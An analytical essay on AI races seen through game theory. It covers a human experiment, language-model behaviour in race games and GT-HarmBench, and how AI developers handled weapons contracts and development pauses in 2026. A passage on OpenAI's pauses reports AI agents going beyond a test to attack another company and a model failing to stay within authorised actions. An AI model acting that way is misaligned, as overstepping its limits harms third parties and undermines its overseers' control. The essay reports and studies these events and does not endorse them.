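If the finish line is far away, what the players earn each round matters more than the prize. In the main example, an unsafe player takes a larger share of the current market and doesn't pay for precautions. Before any setback, each player earns 1 per round if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6.

If nobody monitors the players, mutual unsafe play gives each an average of 2(1 − p), which is better for both than mutual safety when the risk is below 50%. But conditional safety has the advantage over constant unsafe play at any risk above 25%. So between 25% and 50%, the players tend to become safe even though they would earn more if they all played unsafely. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race.

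This conclusion depends on a questionable detail of their formulas, which apply the setback risk only to players that are always unsafe. A conditionally safe player that meets an unsafe one also plays unsafe in every round but the first, yet the formulas assign it no risk. If it faced the same risk, conditional safety would have the advantage only when the risk was above 50%, which is also where mutual safety becomes better for both players, so the case for encouraging risk-taking between 25% and 50% would disappear.

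When a monitor catches an unsafe player, that player earns nothing for the round. In a long race, a 50% chance of detection per round is enough to favour constant safety, even if there is no risk of a setback. In a short race, the same monitoring has no effect, because a player who loses a round's earnings can still win the prize. Similarly, fining an automated lender one day's interest would not change its behaviour if it was about to win the whole market.

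Later versions of the model add rewards and penalties, voluntary safety commitments, and networks of players. According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, this work shows that incentives and institutions can change how common unsafe behaviour is. The short-race examples suggest why the same measure could work in one race and do damage in another:

- At a risk of 20%, a penalty large enough to make both players safe would lower each one's payoff from 60 to 50.
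- At 50%, a voluntary commitment would fail unless breaking it cost more than 25, the gain from cutting corners alone.
- At 70%, a commitment without a penalty could work if it made each player confident enough in the other.

In a network, players also face different numbers of rivals. At the same level of risk, a developer with one close competitor may have good reason to be safe while a developer with nine does not.

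### How people played

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published an experiment in which pairs of people played a race like this one online. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analyses the choices of 338 participants. Each participant represented a company, and in every round both members of a pair chose "SAFE" or "UNSAFE" at the same time. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5 steps. Each round had the same payoffs as the long race (1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2).

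The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. A winner that had made unsafe choices could have a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of its choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers always kept their earnings.

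We can see which game each group was playing by comparing the expected total payoffs of someone who always plays safe and someone who always plays unsafe, using the article's formulas. The last column shows the average share of unsafe choices from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Game between the two fixed strategies | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64.0% |
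| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt that favours unsafe play | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt that favours safe play | 56.4% |

None of the groups played a prisoner's dilemma in this sense, since that would have required a maximum risk between about 13% and 51%. The 60% and 90% groups both faced stag hunts. For playing safe to be the better choice, a player choosing between the two fixed strategies needs to be 68% confident that the other will play safe when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 3% confident when it is 90%.

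Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how often they played unsafe, but the data did not support this either.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after noticing that many people started with an unsafe move and then responded to their rival. This group played unsafe more often, but the evidence that risk caused the difference is weak. The difference only just passes the usual statistical test, and it disappears in an analysis that accounts for age, sex, nationality and attitudes to risk. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

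Playing unsafe more than half the time is not necessarily irrational when the maximum risk is 90%, because people can mix their moves. Someone who plays unsafe once in nine rounds faces only a 10% chance of a setback, and that one move is enough to beat a rival that always plays safe. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium in any of the three groups once players can use conditional strategies. At 90%, the equilibrium strategy among the four that the article considers is to start safe and then copy the rival. Against an unsafe rival, this leaves the player half a step behind, where it earns money each round with no risk of a setback.

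Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the experiment. If payoffs strongly influence whom people copy, the model predicts almost constant unsafe play at 10% and 60% and almost none at 90%, which is far from what people did. The model fits much better if payoffs have little influence and players often switch strategies at random. But if the model's four strategies were equally common, about half of all choices would be unsafe whatever the payoffs, so the better fit is not much evidence that payoffs explain the behaviour.

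#### Responding to the rival

The researchers chose the following exploratory analyses after seeing the data. In a simple analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. This resembles the conditional strategies in the theory and suggests that one player's decision to cut corners can lead the other to do the same. People who began with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to play unsafe later.

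The effect is less certain than it looks, because some pairs may just have been two people who liked taking risks. In a different analysis, which gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence on falling behind, the effect the article is named after, is weaker. After a round in which both players were safe, each step that a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these associations shows cause and effect, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier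 in the race.

#### What a £2 prize can tell us

The experiment took about 20 minutes, and participants could earn a bonus of at most £5. A setback cost them a few pounds, whereas a lender could lose its business and a state could lose a war. People might take more risks when so little is at stake, but a firm trying to survive might take risks that a comfortable participant would not. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

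Unlike the participants, firms and states can also talk to each other, sign contracts, hire inspectors and ask a government to intervene. Their decisions pass through boards and ministries, where someone may object. The participants could read the word "UNSAFE" on the screen, but a manager considering whether to dismiss loan officers may sincerely disagree with colleagues about whether the officers prevent any harm.

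Only winners can have a setback in the experiment, so second place is safe even for a player that has been cutting corners. In practice, an automated lender that came second could still go bankrupt from its own bad loans. The experiment also left out harm to anyone else, so we can't learn from it how people behave when their rival or the public would share the damage.

Despite these limits, the experiment is useful evidence that people respond to risk less than a simple reading of the models suggests. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% should have made safe play much more attractive, but people hardly reacted. A regulator that relies on private risk alone to restrain firms assumes that firms respond to it more than these participants did.

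### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to language models (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Each model played against copies of itself, and the main comparison with people covers the first five rounds. People played unsafe 56% of the time on average. GPT-5.4-nano was close to that at 54%, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Claude Opus 5 (33%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and GPT-5-nano (17%) played unsafe less often than people did.

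The models also reacted differently to risk. The next table gives their rates over whole races, alongside the human rates from the experiment.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
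| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply, playing unsafe almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%. If it played equally often at each level, its overall rate of 33% suggests that it rarely played unsafe at 60% either. This is close to what two players would do if they could agree on a fixed strategy, because mutual unsafe play yields a slightly higher payoff at 10% and mutual safe play yields a much higher one at 60% and 90%. Such agreement is easy here because each copy of the model plays against another copy. The same model might do worse against a rival that reasoned differently.

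A language model with the same average as people is not necessarily a good stand-in for them, because it may reach that average in a very different way. Pham and colleagues grouped the races by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People's races included all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's followed just three. The best predictor of unsafe play was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, but the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano.

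In races with three to five copies of a model, unsafe play did not rise steadily as players were added. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These results don't refute the prediction that more players make safety harder, because the payoffs and prompt length also changed, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

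#### Rules recalled and rules applied

A model can return a valid move without understanding the race. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in detail on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% about expected payoffs. They did not run this test on the seven models above, so how well those models understood the game is uncertain.

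Wording changed Qwen's behaviour even when the rules stayed the same. It played unsafe 52% of the time with the standard instructions and 61% when the prompt also showed correct arithmetic for the next move. When the same game was told through different stories, its rate of unsafe play ranged from 0% to about 33%. When the letters P and Q replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe", its behaviour depended on which letter stood for which move. The model failed the comprehension test for these versions, so the results are better evidence of its sensitivity to prompts than of its strategy.

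Instructions about character had an even larger effect on more capable models. Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as anything from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the first extreme to the second raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relationship with unsafe play. A persona works as an instruction to behave in a certain way, so we can't treat a cautious prompt as a simulation of a cautious firm.

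### Language models in one-shot dilemmas

*GT-HarmBench*, first released in February 2026 and since revised, covers a wider range of situations. Its 1,535 stories about risks from AI include 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 317 stag hunts and 379 games of chicken. GPT-5.1 wrote the stories from a public database of AI risks and checked their quality. Two people also sorted 30 of them by game and agreed on 26. In the current version, fifteen models each play both sides of every story once, without communicating.

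Overall, they made the choice that would maximise the two players' combined payoff 61% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, that choice is to cooperate. The table shows the rate for four models and the average for all fifteen.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
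| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of fifteen models | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Players that cared only about their own payoffs would never cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but might in a stag hunt. Gemini 3 Flash roughly follows this pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma, the opposite of what we would predict from the payoffs. These two models may treat the prisoner's dilemma as a moral choice and the stag hunt as a choice between a safe option and a gamble, though the two sets of stories also differ in other ways.

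The drone scenario shows how much the choice of model can matter. Playing the defence minister, Claude Opus 4.5 chose verifiable limits on autonomous weapons, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. The result is relevant to human control only if the limits would require a person to confirm each strike. Even then, it shows how two models complete a story, not what a defence ministry would do, because neither model had a country to defend or voters to answer to.

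The result also depends on how the payoffs are presented. Adding explicit numbers to the prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken lowered the rate of socially best choices by about 11 percentage points on average. When given only the payoffs, without a story, the models defected in about 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas, so much of their cooperation came from the stories. A government that asked a model for advice might get advice to hold back if it described the dangers, but advice to speed up if it supplied a table of payoffs for the same decision.

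The researchers then added five kinds of help to the prompts: messages between the players, contracts, penalties, side payments and a trusted mediator. All five raised the average rate of socially best choices in the six models tested. The mediator, which recommends a move to each player, raised it most, by 31 percentage points. But in chicken, messages raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 26%, and contracts raised it to 38%. The models often drove straight on when the prompt included an assurance that the other driver would swerve. The contracts existed only as text in the prompt, so the test didn't measure how well a court-enforced contract would work.

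## What the conduct of AI developers suggests about the payoffs

People playing for £2 have little to lose, whereas an AI developer that holds back can lose contracts worth billions or fall behind its rivals. Several developers faced this choice in 2026, and the three main games lead to different predictions about what they would do:

- In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, restraint should not last without enforcement, even if every developer has promised it.
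- In a stag hunt, developers should offer to hold back if others do, and rivals that believe the offer should match it.
- In a harmony game, a developer should hold back whatever its rivals do.

These predictions overlap. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may also make conditional offers. A player in a stag hunt that expects its rivals to go ahead will go ahead too, so from outside the game looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Acts that involve a sacrifice are better evidence than statements, because players in both games have reason to call on their rivals to hold back.

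Most of the cases from 2026 concern the pace of AI development, and only the dispute over autonomous weapons is directly about human control. Pace and human control are separate issues. A company can stop training its next model while its customers let the current one decide everything, or train at full speed while a person makes every important decision.

### Autonomous weapons

In February 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic that it would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human in the loop. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the company's chief executive refused to add these uses.

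Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. He objected to them only because today's AI is too unreliable and proper safeguards don't exist yet. He said the department had turned down an offer to work together on reliability. Nothing in his refusal depended on what rival companies did, which is what we would expect in a harmony game.

The refusal was expensive for Anthropic. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government designated the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

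The California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and it blocked the wider bans. But in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. That ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from its own work and its contractors' work for it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026), and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

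In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a company that cared only about revenue would probably have given in. Anthropic may have expected a misfiring weapon to harm it more than losing the business would, or valued its reputation with staff and customers, or cared about the outcome for its own sake. Each motive would raise the payoff from restraint, and we can't tell from Anthropic's conduct which mattered.

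#### What rivals agreed to

OpenAI reached a deal with the department the day after Amodei's statement. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) described OpenAI's red lines as similar to Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use its AI for all lawful purposes, but the AI may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

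This clause protects human control only as far as the existing rules do. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and she asked how the department decides what is appropriate.

OpenAI gives two further reasons for confidence. It says the contract refers to today's rules, so the department could not escape the limit by relaxing them later. It also provides its models only through the cloud, and says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. Cloud-only access would make it harder to put the model inside a drone. But an AI system in a data centre could still propose hundreds of targets for an officer to approve at a glance, which would effectively automate the decision.

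In May, the Department of War announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives their purpose as "lawful operational use". Warren complained that the department had not disclosed the terms, so we can't tell which of the eight insisted on human control. She also cited a report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

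The department denies wanting weapons without human involvement, DW reported. If that is true, the dispute was mainly about whether a supplier or the government sets the limits. The appeals court's majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse authorised tasks. But OpenAI also runs its own safeguards, so the department evidently doesn't object to every restriction a supplier builds in.

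Rivals showed some support for a common position. OpenAI asked the department to offer all AI companies the same terms and opposed the designation of Anthropic. More than 100 Google workers asked for similar limits on their company's models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) lists OpenAI employees among its supporters in court. Employees don't set company policy, but they may influence it because companies compete to hire them.

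#### A penalty for restraint

Anthropic's customer penalized it for keeping humans in the loop, the reverse of a regulator fining automation. We can add this penalty to the high-harm example by treating the two lenders as AI suppliers. This assumes that a supplier's permission determines whether a human approves each strike, and that a failed weapon would hurt both suppliers, perhaps through a backlash against the whole industry.

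| Who pays a penalty of 2 for restraint | R | T | P | S | Game | Confidence in the rival needed to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 4.4 | 2 | −0.4 | Stag hunt | 60% |
| Only a supplier that restrains alone | 6 | 4.4 | 2 | −2.4 | Stag hunt | 73% |
| Every supplier that restrains | 4 | 4.4 | 2 | −2.4 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |

The second row is probably closest to what happened. The department could blacklist Anthropic because other companies were willing to supply AI. If every leading developer had refused, the department could not have blacklisted them all without losing access to the most capable AI. The penalty therefore makes it riskier for a developer to show restraint alone, but may not remove the benefit if all of them do so.

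The assumption about permission is the weak point. If the department can get the same capability from another company, Anthropic's refusal stops Claude from making the decision but doesn't keep a human in charge of any weapon.

### The promise to pause

Two days before Amodei's refusal, Anthropic dropped a different kind of restraint, a commitment to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The commitment was in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, but is not in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February.

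GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises Anthropic's argument that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because Anthropic might otherwise fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. Anthropic turned some of its commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, but did not lower any safeguards already in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which was still in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July.

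This argument is about fear (P − S). It fits a stag hunt in which Anthropic had too little confidence in its rivals, but it fits a prisoner's dilemma equally well, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also drop a promise that nobody enforced. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether Anthropic would keep the promise if its rivals also made it, which they never did.

Anthropic (2026) described the policy as a voluntary framework when it announced the change, so the company could revise it without anyone's consent. Some people had expected a firmer commitment. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Odysseus had his crew bind him. If rivals had also believed this, they would have learned from the change to trust such promises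 less.

In the same week, Anthropic abandoned one unilateral commitment and accepted heavy losses to keep another, possibly because a company that refuses a military contract loses revenue but can still build better models, whereas one that pauses development could fall permanently behind. The same company can face something close to a harmony game when deciding about weapons and a stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma when deciding how fast to develop AI.

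### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed accidents with its own systems. In July, a group of its AI agents went beyond a test they were in and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

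After further incidents in September, OpenAI paused other training and tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

OpenAI did not make these pauses conditional on what its rivals did. This is consistent with a temporary harmony game, in which the danger to the company itself outweighs what it gains by going faster. Another attack could bring lawsuits and drive away customers, and OpenAI would bear most of those losses.

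The pauses were also a response to agents doing things that no human had authorised. But they don't show that OpenAI would keep people in charge once its systems became reliable. If fewer accidents made automation less harmful to the company itself, the temptation to automate could return even if some shared danger remained.

### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises the three steps it proposes. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits, with limited exemptions from antitrust law. Governments would then seek a global agreement, particularly with China, that deals with the risk of secret cheating.

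Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk backed the essay within days (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The news agency ANI reported that Altman also pledged to match the commitment on evaluators.

One company made an offer and its closest rival, OpenAI, promised to match it, which looks more like a stag hunt than anything else that happened in 2026. But OpenAI promised to match inspection, not a slower pace. Inspection alone could be enough for cooperation in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

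Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement between major laboratories rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His position makes sense if each company already has enough reason to be careful, but not if much of the harm falls on others. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, which makes the US government less likely to enforce a slowdown.

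#### What happened in November

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January. He said no particular incident had caused the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to working on safety and security, but smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the lost time.

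Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over an American rival, a six-week delay could use up nearly half of it, compared with 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese developer. Amodei also supports three bills to tighten export controls on advanced technology such as AI chips, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. If the bills slowed Chinese developers, American companies would lose less by holding back.

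The delay concerns pace, but another of Anthropic's measures is more directly about human control. Anthropic doesn't let a newly trained model that advances the frontier work on future models for 14 days, except on safety research. Amodei worries about recursive self-improvement and wants people to have time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one. The wait doesn't guarantee that people will make the important decisions after it ends. To treat it as restraint in the sense used for the lenders, we have to assume that people use the time to understand the model and remain able to stop it.

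Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. The gap suggests that Anthropic would accept a much longer delay if its rivals had to accept it too. He also wrote that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. A company might want such a law in a prisoner's dilemma or in a stag hunt with several rivals, so Amodei's support for one doesn't show which game Anthropic is in.

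Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a proposal for laboratories to agree on limits, with safeguards before each step up. Altman said the limits were needed so that people "remain in control of the future" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Such limits are more closely related to human control than a pause in training is, but they don't require anyone to review an AI's decisions.

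Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The releases came after the September call to slow down but before Anthropic announced its delay, so they don't show how Google would respond to that delay. A release is also weak evidence of how fast a company is training its next model.

### Other reasons to hold back

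Companies may slow down for reasons that have little to do with shared danger. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. If every developer would make more money if they all spent less, they would welcome a joint slowdown even if it made nobody safer. They would be in a prisoner's dilemma over spending, much like firms in a price war, and customers might prefer that they keep competing.

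Rules could also protect the companies that ask for them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei's proposals would let established laboratories write the rules and keep others out. He also objects that Amodei doesn't say what would keep regulators in check. These are reasons to be suspicious of the proposed laws, but a wish to exclude newcomers explains Anthropic's delay less well, since a company that wanted only that could have kept training while it lobbied.

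Anthropic may also have wanted to please public investors. It listed its shares on 19 November and announced the delay eleven days later. The shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If investors rewarded the delay, restraint may have cost the company nothing. But the shares had fallen the week before, and Reuters reported on the same day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption. Either could help explain the one-day rise, so it is poor evidence that investors like caution.

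Restraint may also help a company recruit. When new employees say they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Imitation would then help restraint spread. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name a practice just to fit in. He also objects that while Anthropic spreads good practices, its own progress pushes its rivals to go faster.

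Outside checks offer some evidence on whether Anthropic has slowed down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The delay had barely begun, so the finding doesn't contradict it, but a rival reading the estimate would have reason to doubt that Anthropic was falling behind. An inspection that reveals a company's strength, as this one did, can also make a close rival less willing to hold back.

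Antitrust law makes the absence of a firm agreement between developers hard to interpret. Companies that agreed to slow down might face accusations of collusion, which is why Amodei wants limited exemptions. The developers may have stopped at public statements because they would break any agreement, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or because they fear legal penalties for making one.
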